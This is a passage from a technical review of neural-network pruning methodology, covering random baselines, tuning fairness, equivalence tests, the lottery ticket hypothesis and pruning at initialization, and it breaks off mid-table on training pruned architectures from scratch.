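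That doesn't make magnitude the better score, because the Taylor experiment had retrained for only about 25 epochs. Wang and colleagues propose that a claimed advantage should come from the pruning, not from the original training or the retraining. In another experiment they removed 95% of the filters from the layers they pruned in a ResNet-34. After 60 epochs of retraining, accuracy was 77.81% with a starting learning rate of 0.01 and 70.53% with a rate of 0.001. Another 180 epochs at the lower rate raised accuracy to 77.33%, closing most of the gap. The network with the lower rate hadn't finished training at 60 epochs, so a short retraining schedule can favour whichever selection recovers faster.

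Randomly pruned networks need to be retrained as carefully as methodically pruned ones. *Network Pruning That Matters* (Le and Hua, 2021) showed that randomly pruned networks with a better learning-rate schedule could beat methodically pruned ones with the conventional schedule. This deliberately unequal comparison shows how large a difference retraining alone can make.

Using identical settings on both sides can make a comparison unfair. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, examined earlier claims that new optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) were 1.4 to 2 times faster than the standard one. Once every optimizer was well tuned, the speedup fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The best settings for one optimizer could be poor for another, so copying them across had put the baseline at a disadvantage.

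A fairer procedure is to give both sides the same list of settings, the same number of trials and the same length of training, then let each use its own best setting. The tester can tune the random side on a few extra draws and keep the chosen setting for all the draws used in the comparison. The same applies to the learning rate when researchers fine-tune only the selected weights.

Tuning should use validation data set aside for this purpose, not test data. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), tuning on test data always raised the average score, but in 35 of 40 combinations of network and benchmark the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Because the scores all rose by similar amounts, tuning on test data should have little effect on a comparison if both sides do it. It is a greater concern if only the proposed method gets this extra tuning and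 its lead is a few tenths of a point.

### Too easy, too hard, or in between

A single budget can hide a real difference. If the tester repeats the invented experiment at three sparsities, the results might look like this:

| Weights removed (invented figures) | Method | Middle 90% of layer-matched draws |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.1 | 92.9 to 93.3 |
| 90% | 91.0 | 90.3 to 90.9 |
| 99.5% | 10.2 | 9.8 to 10.4 |

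When 20% of the weights are removed, the network has so many spare weights that any selection works (a ceiling effect). At 99.5%, every network is at chance accuracy for ten classes (a floor effect). We can't judge the scores from these two ties, because even a perfect selection might have tied at those levels.

Frankle and colleagues divide sparsities in a similar way. They call a sparsity trivial if random pruning before training still gives full accuracy, matching if random pruning loses accuracy but the best methods that use information from training don't, and extreme if even those methods lose accuracy. For the image classifier VGG-16, random pruning kept full accuracy up to 20% sparsity and magnitude pruning after training kept it up to 93.1%, so most of the useful comparisons lie between those two sparsities.

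Blalock and colleagues recommend at least five budgets and suggest compression ratios of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which correspond to sparsities from 50% to about 97%. The ranking of methods can change with the budget. In their experiments on one version of VGG, the Taylor score applied across the whole network did best at compression ratios below about ten, but not above. Results become noisier near the point where accuracy collapses. At a ratio of 16, the same method gave accuracies of 0.88 and 0.61 with different random seeds, because each seed chose a different small batch of images to compute the scores. The budgets that separate methods best may therefore need the most repeated runs.

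Many methods trade one goal against another, so testing equal numbers of parameters doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose that deleting 1,000 chosen weights reduces an unwanted behaviour from 60% to 30% of cases and lowers general accuracy from 70% to 64%. Deleting 1,000 random weights reduces the behaviour only to 58% and leaves accuracy at 69.8%. Deleting the chosen weights reduces the behaviour more, but it also lowers accuracy more.

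The tester can settle this by deleting more random weights until the behaviour also falls to 30%. If accuracy has dropped to 45% by then, the method's selection was much more precise. If accuracy is still 64%, the method only caused the same general damage by deleting fewer weights. When it is difficult to match a single level, the tester can vary the strength of both interventions and plot behaviour against accuracy for each. Unlearning research has its own measures of the trade-off between forgetting and keeping the knowledge a model should retain.

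### Draws, seeds and test questions

If each network also had its own training seed, the spread of 0.2 points among the 99 draws has two sources. Some masks are better than others, and the same mask gives different results with different seeds. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.12 between masks and 0.16 between seeds. If the two sources are independent, the total standard deviation is √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20.

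Testers often run their own method with several seeds and report the average, which varies less than a single run. They should then average each random mask over the same number of seeds, because comparing an average with single runs makes the method look less unusual than it is. With a standard deviation of 0.12 between masks and 0.16 between seeds, averaging four seeds per mask reduces the standard deviation of the random results from 0.20 to √(0.12² + 0.16²/4), or about 0.14. The method's lead of 0.4 over the average random mask is then 2.8 standard deviations instead of 2.0.

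Training one random mask with 100 seeds gives a precise result for that mask but almost no information about other random masks. One-shot removal involves no training seed, but a score may still depend on the text sample used to compute it.

The text sample a method uses can change which method wins. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, which shrink a language model by storing its weights in four bits each and use a small text sample to limit the error this causes. In each of five runs, both methods received the same new sample, drawn from the same source every time. The winner changed between runs in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark. The average over five samples was more stable in most combinations. GPTQ and AWQ don't select weights, but Wanda and the gradient scores also depend on a sample, so testers should repeat their comparisons with new samples too.

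Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured sources of variation separately by varying one 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the search for good settings contributed about as much as the starting weights. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement. They recommend changing as many sources as possible from run to run, because varying only the one that takes the least computing gives a misleadingly narrow spread.

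The test set is a sample, so measured accuracy has sampling error. For a classifier with 91% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error from this source alone is √(0.91 × 0.09/10,000), or about 0.29 percentage points. Much of this error cancels when both networks are tested on the same images, so the tester should compare their results image by image.

Comparisons between pairs of training runs aren't independent when the pairs share a seed. Five seeds form ten pairs, for example, but each seed appears in four of them. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* accounts for this when measuring how similar features are across training runs. It also calculates a separate chance level for each similarity measure, because a score that would be high on one measure may be what random features get on another.

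The comparison is easiest to judge when the tester reports the score of every random draw, or at least the number of draws, their average score, their spread and the method's rank among them. Readers who see only the average could miss a few random masks that did better than the method.

### Showing that two selections are equal

A p-value of 0.30 could mean that the method's scores are no better than chance or that the test was too small to detect their effect. With five random draws, even a perfect method would get a non-significant result.

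To support a claim of equality, the tester chooses an equivalence margin in advance, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out the method being better than chance by more than the margin, and the other tests whether they rule out it being worse by more than the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the method is equivalent to chance within the margin. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

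With a margin of 0.5 points, four invented results would read as follows:

| Method's lead over the average draw | 90% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.0 | Better by more than the margin |
| 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.45 | Better, but by too little to matter |
| 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | Equal within the margin |
| 0.2 | −0.9 to 1.3 | Undecided |

Many papers would describe both of the last two results as "no significant difference", though only one of them is evidence of equality.

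Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect of interest and specifying it beforehand. In the invented example, a tester might decide that the choice of individual weights matters only if it adds at least half a point to what the split between layers achieves. Readers who prefer a different margin can see the choice and dispute it. A tester who sets the margin after seeing the results can make it wide enough to count almost any difference as equal.

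Equality usually takes more data than people expect. Suppose two models give different results (one right, one wrong) on a share d of the questions. Singh calculates how many questions are needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin m, if the models are truly equal:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d/m².

The two constants come from the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of success. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the GPTQ and AWQ versions had nearly the same scores, 74.28% and 73.70%, but 9.12% of the questions were right only with GPTQ and 8.54% only with AWQ. The share that only one version got right, d, is therefore 0.1766. With a margin of two points, n is about 2,730, while the test used 1,000 questions. Halving the margin would quadruple n. The calculation covers only the sampling of questions, and variation between masks and seeds adds further uncertainty.

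### Reporting practice since 2020

In a 2020 review of 81 pruning papers, Blalock and colleagues found that the published results rarely allowed this kind of comparison. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs in 195 combinations, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their pruning method with any earlier one, and another quarter compared it with just one. Most reported three or fewer points on the trade-off between size and accuracy, often only one.

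The measurements were inconsistent as well. Some papers used "compression ratio" to mean the original size divided by the new size, and others used it to mean the share removed. Three papers gave different figures for the number of operations needed to run the same network, AlexNet: 371, 724 and 1,500 million. Results varied nearly as much between ways of retraining after magnitude pruning as between pruning methods. In their own experiments, Blalock and colleagues could make the weaker of two methods look better by starting it from a different trained network, even when they measured only the change in accuracy.

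Their checklist includes uniform and layer-matched random baselines, magnitude baselines, repeated runs and error bars. Three years later, Wang and colleagues found that the most common comparison still held only the starting network fixed, so the length and learning rate of retraining could vary.

A more recent audit by Singh examined 16 related claims, from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, that a compressed language model is as good as the original. None came with an equivalence margin set in advance, or with the answers to individual questions for the tasks in the claim. Five had too little information to assess. Ten of the other 11 were based on enough questions to test a margin of two points, so the main problem was the missing margins and data rather than small test sets. The sample is small and doesn't represent the whole field, and the audit doesn't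 cover random baselines.

### What a win, a tie or a loss means

In the table below, a win means the method beats the baseline by more than chance variation would explain, and a loss means the baseline beats the method by that standard. A tie means the two differ by no more than a margin fixed in advance. A result is undecided if it supports none of these conclusions.

| Baseline | Win | Tie | Loss |
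|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | The selection is better than an arbitrary one, for whatever reason | An arbitrary selection of this size would do | The selection does harm, perhaps by emptying a layer |
| Layer-matched random | Something within the layers matters, such as individual weights or whole neurons | The split between layers accounts for the result | The scores choose badly within layers |
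| Matched by magnitude | The scores capture more than weight size | Layer, matrix and size account for the result | Among weights of similar size, the scores pick the wrong ones |
| Disjoint random | The chosen parameters are better than the rest | Other parameters do just as well | The method passed over better parameters |
| Trivial rule | The extra analysis pays off | The simple rule is enough | The simple rule is better |
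| Oracle substitute | The substitute wasn't a true upper bound | Little room for improvement over the substitute | Better selections exist |

Results against different baselines can be more informative when read together. For example, a method that loses to uniform random pruning but beats layer-matched draws chooses well within each layer but divides the budget badly between layers, so it might work with a better split.

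If a method loses to the random baseline, researchers should check the experiment before blaming the scores. The random networks may have had better settings, or the method may have cut off so many paths that its network had fewer working weights. If the method still loses after these problems are corrected, inverting the scores will show whether they rank the weights backwards or have some other fault.

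Each conclusion applies only to the networks, data, budgets and repair that the tester used. For example, a method can tie with the random baseline after long retraining even if the two differed greatly immediately after removal. A win doesn't show that the method found the only parameters that could do the job, because another set that neither the method nor the random draws selected might work equally well. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* states this limit for its own p-value.

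## Do methods that prune before training beat a random choice of weights?

Pruning a trained network reduces the computation needed to run it, but only after the full network has been trained. Pruning before training would save some of the training computation too. However, an untrained network's weights are random, so an attribution score has little to measure. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed several methods for scoring weights at this stage, known as pruning at initialization. Two groups tested these methods in 2020 and found that the methods' choice of individual weights was no better than a random choice that kept the same number in each layer. Later methods have done better, but they take more computation, and the best ones wait until the network has trained a little.

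### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Much of the interest in early pruning comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), in which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could do the same job. Trained alone from its original starting values, this "winning ticket" matches the full network's test accuracy after no more training steps than the full network needs. They found such subnetworks by iterative magnitude pruning:

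1. Train the network from its random starting values.
2. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights with the smallest magnitude.
3. Return the surviving weights to their starting values and train again.
4. Repeat until the network reaches the target sparsity.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so 11 rounds leave about 8.6% (0.8¹¹). At 160 epochs per round, that takes 1,760 epochs. The procedure can therefore show that a good subnetwork existed at the start, but only after training the network many times. Frankle and Carbin hoped their result would lead to training schemes that find winning tickets early.

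The original procedure is also less reliable on larger networks. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) explains that resetting the surviving weights to their values from an early epoch, instead of their starting values, finds winning tickets more reliably in these networks. This variant is called lottery ticket rewinding.

### How to score an untrained network

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, proposed pruning the network once, before any training. Their method attaches a multiplier cⱼ to each weight wⱼ. All the multipliers start at 1, and setting one to 0 deletes its weight. SNIP measures how steeply the loss L changes with each multiplier. Because the network now uses cⱼwⱼ in place of wⱼ, the chain rule gives, at cⱼ = 1,

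|∂L/∂cⱼ| = |wⱼ · ∂L/∂wⱼ|.

This is the first-order Taylor score, computed on a sample of training data. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) derives the score and notes that the slope only approximates the effect of setting the multiplier to zero.

GraSP tries to keep the network easy to train. If g is the gradient of the loss, a small training step of size η lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so a larger gradient means faster learning at first. Deleting wⱼ changes the gradient by about −wⱼ times column j of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The squared length of the gradient then changes by about −2wⱼ(Hg)ⱼ. GraSP drops the factor of 2 and uses

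−wⱼ(Hg)ⱼ

as its score. It removes the weights with the highest scores, because deleting them should increase the gradient the most.

SynFlow uses no data. It replaces every weight by its absolute value, feeds the network an input of all ones, and adds up the outputs to get R. Each weight's score is |wⱼ · ∂R/∂wⱼ|, which equals the product of the weight magnitudes along each path through that weight, summed over all such paths. SynFlow prunes in 100 rounds and recomputes the scores in each round.

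For example, in a network with four weights, one input reaches one output through two hidden neurons. The weights are 0.5 and 2 on the first path and 1 and 0.1 on the second. SynFlow scores each weight in this network by the product of the weights on its path, which is 1.0 for the first path and 0.1 for the second. To remove half the weights, it deletes the second path and leaves the first intact. Magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 and the 0.5, one from each path, leaving no path from the input to the output.

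Lee and colleagues concluded that the connections SNIP keeps are relevant to the task. However, Frankle and colleagues point out that the SNIP paper compared the method with baselines only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The GraSP paper did include random pruning as a baseline. None of the three original papers shuffled a mask within each layer, so none could separate the effect of which weights are kept from the effect of how many are kept in each layer.

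### Scrambled data and shuffled masks

In 2020, Su and colleagues found that methods such as SNIP and GraSP did about as well with corrupted data as with real data, so the methods' scores used almost nothing about what the images showed. Shuffling the masks within layers did no harm either.

If neither the data nor the positions matter, a fixed rule for the keep-ratios might replace the scores entirely. Su and colleagues tried this with what they called random tickets. In a network with L layers, they made the keep-ratio of layer l proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1) and chose the weights within each layer at random. They set the keep-ratio of the final classification layer separately. For five layers the formula gives 30, 20, 12, 6 and 2, so the first layer keeps fifteen times as large a share of its weights as the fifth.

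They tested the rule on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. With 98% of VGG19's weights removed, random tickets reached 92.45% accuracy, GraSP 91.90% and SNIP 81.37%. SNIP's results had a spread of about 18 points between runs, which suggests that some runs failed completely while others trained normally. Vysogorets and Kempe found that SNIP disconnects VGG19 early, which supports this explanation. SNIP's low average is therefore mostly evidence of a bad split at this sparsity, and the comparison with GraSP is more informative about ordinary performance.

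The random tickets involved some human judgement. Su and colleagues chose a formula that favours early layers after seeing how much the split between layers mattered, and a different kind of network might need another formula. But the formula uses no information about individual weights, and the random tickets still did slightly better than GraSP.

One existing method did pass their tests. It prunes a trained network, keeps the surviving weights at their trained values, and retrains with the learning rate reset to its earlier, higher level. Combining this method with their own keep-ratios improved its results, so the benefits of choosing how many weights to keep in each layer and choosing which ones to keep can add up.

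### Why one random baseline loses and another ties

Frankle and colleagues compared SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning, all applied before training, with uniform random pruning. The early methods usually won. The table gives the highest sparsity at which each approach still reached the full network's accuracy on two of the four networks:

| Network and images | Random, before training | SynFlow | SNIP | Magnitude, after training |
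|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 59% | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 20% | 79% | 89.3% | 96.5% |

On the other two, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, no early method kept full accuracy at higher sparsities than random pruning did. Magnitude pruning after training kept full accuracy up to 73.8% sparsity on ResNet-20 and 67.2% on ResNet-50. No early method was best everywhere. On ResNet-20 at these moderate sparsities, even magnitude pruning applied to the still-random weights had the highest accuracy of the early methods.

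Methods that prune before training lost their advantage over random pruning when the random masks kept the same fraction of weights in each layer. Frankle and colleagues shuffled each method's mask within its layers, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Drawing new starting weights under the original mask did not change accuracy. Both changes lowered accuracy when the mask came from magnitude pruning after training.

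Frankle and colleagues found that the methods beat random pruning that removed about the same share of every layer, while Su and colleagues found that a random selection that kept more of the early layers beat the methods. These results don't conflict, because the random selections were different. Both groups also compared the original masks with layer-matched ones and got the same answer. Methods that prune before training divide the remaining weights among layers better than an equal split does, but a person can write down a split that is as good.

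This also weakens a common explanation for why random pruning does poorly. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, attributes the accuracy lost by randomly removing individual weights before training to the importance of specific connections. For the methods in these experiments, a poor choice of how many weights to remove from each layer better explains why random pruning does worse, because shuffling which connections were kept within a layer did not lower accuracy.

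Shuffling SynFlow's mask sometimes improved its results at extreme sparsities on ResNet-20 and ResNet-18. The cause is probably the property that protects complete paths in the four-weight example. Once SynFlow removes one of a neuron's outgoing weights, the neuron's incoming weights lie on fewer paths and their scores fall. The next round is then more likely to remove them, and this can repeat until the whole neuron is gone. At the highest sparsity where pruning after training kept full accuracy on ResNet-18, SynFlow removed 69% of the channels and SNIP removed 32%. Shuffling SynFlow's mask reduced its figure to 3.5%.

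Singh and Liu's measurements of weight distributions suggest a reason why shuffling and redrawing affect accuracy so little. On both networks and all four scoring methods they tested, uniform random pruning moved the distribution of values 2.7 to 6.9 times as far from the original as shuffling or redrawing did. A network that starts with a similar distribution of weights in each layer may train to a similar accuracy.

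Singh and Liu don't present this as a full explanation. They measured similarity but didn't vary it independently of the split, so the similar weights could be a side effect of matching the layers rather than the reason for the equal accuracy. The idea does fit how initialization works, because all the weights in a layer start as independent draws from the same distribution, so no position in the layer has its own function before training.

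### How far random pruning can go

If a pruned network's accuracy depends mostly on how many weights each layer keeps, a better split across layers should make random pruning stronger. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, tested six rules for choosing the split. They suggested that differences in networks, training settings and layer splits could explain why one earlier study had matched full accuracy with random networks that kept 20% of their weights, while Frankle and colleagues had needed to keep about 80%.

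Their main rule, called ERK (Erdős–Rényi-Kernel), comes from the theory of random graphs. For a convolutional layer with a input channels, b output channels and filters of width w and height h, the keep-ratio is proportional to

(a + b + w + h)/(a · b · w · h).

A layer with 16 input channels, 16 output channels and 3 × 3 filters gets 38/2,304, or about 0.0165. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and filters of the same size gets 134/36,864, or about 0.0036. The smaller layer keeps a share of its weights about 4.5 times as large, but the larger layer still keeps about 3.5 times as many weights in total, because the number kept is proportional to a + b + w + h. Like Su and colleagues' formula, ERK needs no data, but it depends on a layer's size and not on its depth.

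Liu and colleagues also used SNIP and GraSP to decide how many weights to keep in each layer. They ran each method, recorded how many weights it kept per layer, discarded its mask and chose the same number in each layer at random. This amounts to using a layer-matched random baseline as a pruning method.

Random pruning worked much better in larger networks. On CIFAR-10, it could hardly match the full accuracy of ResNet-20 or ResNet-32, even with only 10% or 20% of the weights removed, while the much deeper ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 lost no accuracy at 60% to 70% sparsity. With half the weights removed using the ERK split, ResNet-20 reached 91.57%, compared with 92.37% for the full network, and ResNet-110 reached 93.46%, compared with 93.34% for the full network. In the largest networks, even an equal split did about as well as the others.

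Liu and colleagues suggest that large networks still have more weights than they need after pruning. If so, ties between methods on these networks are partly a ceiling effect. The ties show that a random selection is good enough for a large network on an easy task, but another selection could still do better on a harder one.

ImageNet is harder, and there the splits separated. An unpruned Wide ResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50 with more channels, reached 78.11%. Randomly pruned versions did as follows:

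| Weights removed | Random, ERK split | Random, SNIP's split |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76.28% | 77.55% |
| 70% | 74.50% | 76.81% |
| 85% | 68.93% | 73.48% |

At 85% sparsity, SNIP's split beat ERK's by 4.55 points. SNIP's scores therefore contain useful information, even though shuffling removes any record of which individual weights they ranked highest. On CIFAR-10, however, ERK, which uses no scores, did at least as well as the borrowed splits.

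Liu and colleagues report that a randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50 outperformed the full network at lower sparsities. But they trained their sparse ImageNet networks for 100 epochs and the full ones for 90, so a narrow lead could come from the extra training. They also found that a randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50 beat an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same number of weights by about two points, though the pruned network needed twice as many calculations to process an image.

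Researchers have since used random pruning with a good split as an experimental tool. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies random masks to networks that learn from rewards, to separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of selecting weights cleverly. It sets the split with the Erdős–Rényi rule because earlier work had found that equal splits performed worse, especially at high sparsity.

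### What training adds to the scores

The failures of 2020 could have come from the scores or from when the methods applied them. To find out which, Frankle and colleagues trained each network for a while, pruned it, and then trained it again through the whole learning-rate schedule. SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning all gave higher accuracy the later they were applied. They also became more sensitive to shuffling and redrawing, so the particular weights they chose had begun to matter. Random pruning gave the same accuracy no matter when it was applied, so the extra training alone can't account for the improvement.

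Pruning scores had to be computed late in training to work as well as a mask taken from the end of training and applied early. On ResNet-20, lottery ticket rewinding, which uses such a mask, reached an accuracy by pruning at step 1,000 that magnitude pruning didn't match until step 25,000. On ResNet-18, magnitude pruning needed until step 36,000 to match rewinding at step 1,000. Good subnetworks therefore exist early in training, but magnitudes and gradients at that stage don't yet identify them.

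Rewound tickets are the main counterexample to the idea that only the number of weights kept in each layer matters. Shuffling the mask or redrawing the weights lowers their accuracy, so both the positions and the values contribute. But in networks like these, tickets rewound all the way to their random starting values are less accurate, and neither change lowers their accuracy further, just as neither hurts SNIP's masks.

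A fall in accuracy after the weights are redrawn may occur because the mask no longer lines up with the neurons, rather than because it works only with the original starting weights. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. Two training runs may therefore reach much the same solution with the neurons in a different order, and a mask from the first run would then remove the wrong connections in the second. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) proposes this as the reason winning tickets fail with new starting weights. Reordering the mask to fit the new network gave higher accuracy than leaving it unchanged.

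### When do winning tickets exist?

The original experiments had found that redrawing the starting weights ruined a winning ticket, which seems to conflict with the later results. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, traced the conflict to how people trained the networks. They repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 with 91.4% of the weights removed and a low learning rate of 0.005:

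| Training | Full network | Ticket | Same mask, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 epochs, as in the original work | 88.0% | 87.1% | 80.3% |
| 160 epochs | 89.6% | 87.4% | 82.9% |

With the shorter training, the ticket scores within a point of the full network and far above the redrawn version, so it appears to win. With longer training, the full network scores 2.2 points higher than the ticket. At a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reaches 92.3%, well above the ticket, and the original starting weights have no advantage over new ones.

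Ma and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition. A "Jackpot" ticket must come within 0.5 points of the best-trained full network on CIFAR-10. It must also beat the same mask with redrawn weights by more than 0.5 points, whatever learning rate the redrawn version uses, and clearly beat a small ordinary network with the same number of weights. A "secondary prize" ticket only has to match a full network trained at the same learning rate, even if that rate is a poor choice.

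They found no clear Jackpot tickets in nine combinations of network and dataset, though MobileNet-v1 at 83.2% sparsity came close. VGG-16's ticket at 91.4% sparsity matched the full network, but so did the same mask with newly drawn weights, so the original starting values had contributed nothing. Secondary prizes were common on the smaller datasets and absent on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

Their explanation is that a low learning rate doesn't move the weights far. They measured how many of the largest 10% of weights at the start were still among the largest 10% at the end. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 10%. With a low rate the overlap was above chance, so the starting values already resembled the trained ones, which gave an advantage to a ticket that kept them. When the overlap fell to chance, original and redrawn weights trained to the same accuracy. Rewinding to a point after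 the start improved accuracy throughout their experiments. This fits their explanation, because by then the weights have moved some way toward their trained values.

More recent studies haven't settled exactly what a ticket preserves. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for tickets in networks that represent uncertainty about their weights, and found that models depend to varying degrees on the mask and on the starting values. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) argues from very small networks that a ticket preserves starting points close to the features the network will learn, and that training can rebuild the computation from them.

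### Learning the mask instead of scoring weights

The most successful replacements for SNIP and its relatives since the 2020 tests do not score weights one at a time. *Rare Gems* (2022) introduced Gem-Miner, which searches an untrained network for a subnetwork that already performs far above chance, then trains it. The results were comparable to or better than those of iterative magnitude pruning with a short warm-up.

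In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) argue that the older scores fail because weights depend on each other. A first-order score predicts the effect of deleting one weight while all the others remain, but these methods delete nearly all the weights at once. On an untrained VGG-16, SNIP and GraSP often did worse than plain magnitude pruning even on the quantities they are meant to preserve.

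Their own method, Concrete Ticket Search (CTS), learns the whole mask together:

1. It trains the full network briefly, for 7.5 of 160 epochs on ResNet-20, and then freezes the weights.
2. It gives every weight the same probability of staying in the network.
3. It repeatedly samples a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1, and adjusts the probabilities so that the masked network's outputs come closer to the full network's. A second term pushes the expected number of weights toward the target.
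4. It keeps the weights with the highest probabilities and resumes training.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 98.56% of the weights removed, they report these results:

| Method | Computation, in epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GraSP | 160 | 62.59% |
| SNIP | 160 | 67.73% |
| SynFlow | 161 | 70.18% |
| Gem-Miner | 320 | 77.89% |
| CTS, short search | 180 | 79.04% |
| CTS, full search | 320 | 80.26% |
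| Lottery ticket rewinding | 3,058 | 80.90% |

The full network reached 92.12%, so every method lost a lot of accuracy at this sparsity. CTS divided the remaining weights between layers much as SynFlow did, which suggests that most of its ten-point lead comes from which weights it keeps within each layer. Shuffling its mask within layers lowered its accuracy, and so did inverting its ranking.

The table's comparison is uneven because CTS chooses its mask after 7.5 epochs of training, while the three older methods choose theirs before training starts. Arora and Teuscher therefore also ran a version of CTS on untrained weights, with the ordinary training loss as its target. This version beat its own shuffled, inverted and redrawn versions on both ResNet-20 and VGG-16, most clearly at high sparsity. The result shows that a method can pass these tests at initialization, which Frankle and colleagues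 had left open.

The gains are largest where the pruned networks are least accurate. At 99.3% sparsity on ResNet-20, CTS reached 74.0% accuracy and lottery ticket rewinding 68.3%. On ResNet-50 with 90% of the weights removed, CTS reached 66.3% on ImageNet and rewinding 71.3%, while the full network reached 74.77%. CTS also can't match rewinding at the lower sparsities where rewinding loses no accuracy. Someone who wants a smaller network with no loss of accuracy therefore still has no way to choose its weights before training with little computation.

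*Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) avoids fixing the mask early. It starts with a full network, steadily raises the sparsity during a single training run, and updates the mask as the weights change. The results were competitive with pruning at initialization, but the comparison uses accuracies from the earlier papers instead of new runs, so differences in training could account for part of any lead. Nearly all the evidence on lottery tickets comes from image classifiers, and Arora and Teuscher leave open whether their method's advantages carry over to language models.

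## Does the choice of weights still matter when a pruned network is repaired?

After training, a weight's value carries information about the task, so an attribution score has more to measure than it does in an untrained network. But most people who prune a trained network also repair it, and the repair can hide the difference between a good selection and a poor one. A repaired network may owe its accuracy to the choice of weights, to the trained values that the survivors inherited, or to its architecture (how many units each layer has and how they connect). Researchers use different comparisons to separate these:

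| Comparison | What both networks share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen against random units, same repair | Architecture, and inherited values | Which units survive |
| Pruned network against the same architecture trained from scratch | Architecture | Inherited values |
| Pruned architecture against an evenly shrunk one, both trained from scratch | New starting values | Architecture |

### Random filters recover too

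Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, varied which filters they pruned from two image classifiers trained on ImageNet. In VGG-16, they removed a fixed share of the filters from the last convolutional layer, retrained the network for one epoch, and moved back to the layer before it. After pruning every layer, they retrained the whole network for 12 epochs on a tenth of the training images. They ran this procedure with filters chosen by each of six scores and with filters chosen at random. Every run removed the same share of each layer, so the random selection was layer-matched.

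The unpruned network had an accuracy of 69%. The table shows three of the six scores and the random selection:

| Selection | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total magnitude | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| Largest average activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| Random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| Largest gradient | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

Random selection beat four of the six scores at every level. Only total magnitude was clearly better than random selection, by 1.7 to 2.4 points, and its lead shrank with more repair. When Mittal and colleagues retrained the half-pruned networks on all the images, magnitude reached 67.6% and random selection 67.0%. On ResNet-50, random selection led magnitude by 0.4 to 0.8 points throughout. They don't report how much results varied between random draws, so leads this small could be luck.

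Mittal and colleagues also measured accuracy immediately after pruning each layer, before any repair. Random selection did no more damage than the scores did, except in the first four layers, which have few filters and where pruning by magnitude did less damage. Retraining therefore wasn't the only reason for the near-ties, since most of the scores were poor guides to importance even before it.

The choice of filters mattered more in a harder test. Mittal and colleagues pruned 75% of the filters from a network that had to recognise only 52 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 72.9% when they pruned by magnitude and 69.2% when they pruned at random. It was 65.5% when they used a gradient score computed only from images of those 52 classes, which should have found the most relevant filters.

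### Training the small network from scratch

If keeping randomly selected filters works almost as well as keeping chosen ones, the network might not need any of the original filters. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) tested this by training pruned architectures from new random weights. When a person decides in advance to remove half the channels from every layer, the remaining architecture is the same whichever channels are removed, so a network of that shape trained from scratch doesn't depend on which channels the pruning method chose.

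They trained the small networks either for as many epochs as the large network or for longer, to make up for the lower computation per epoch. On ImageNet, the longer schedule had at most twice as many epochs. Some of their ImageNet results:

| Network and what they removed | Pruned, fine-tuned | Scratch, same epochs | Scratch, longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, filters with smallest magnitude | 72.29% | 72.55% | 72.91% |
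| VGG-11, half the channels | 68.62% | 70.00% | 71.18% |
| VGG-16, 60% of individual weights | 73.63% | 71.50% | 73.42% |
| ResNet-50, 60% of individual weights | 76.09% | 73.69% | 74.91% |

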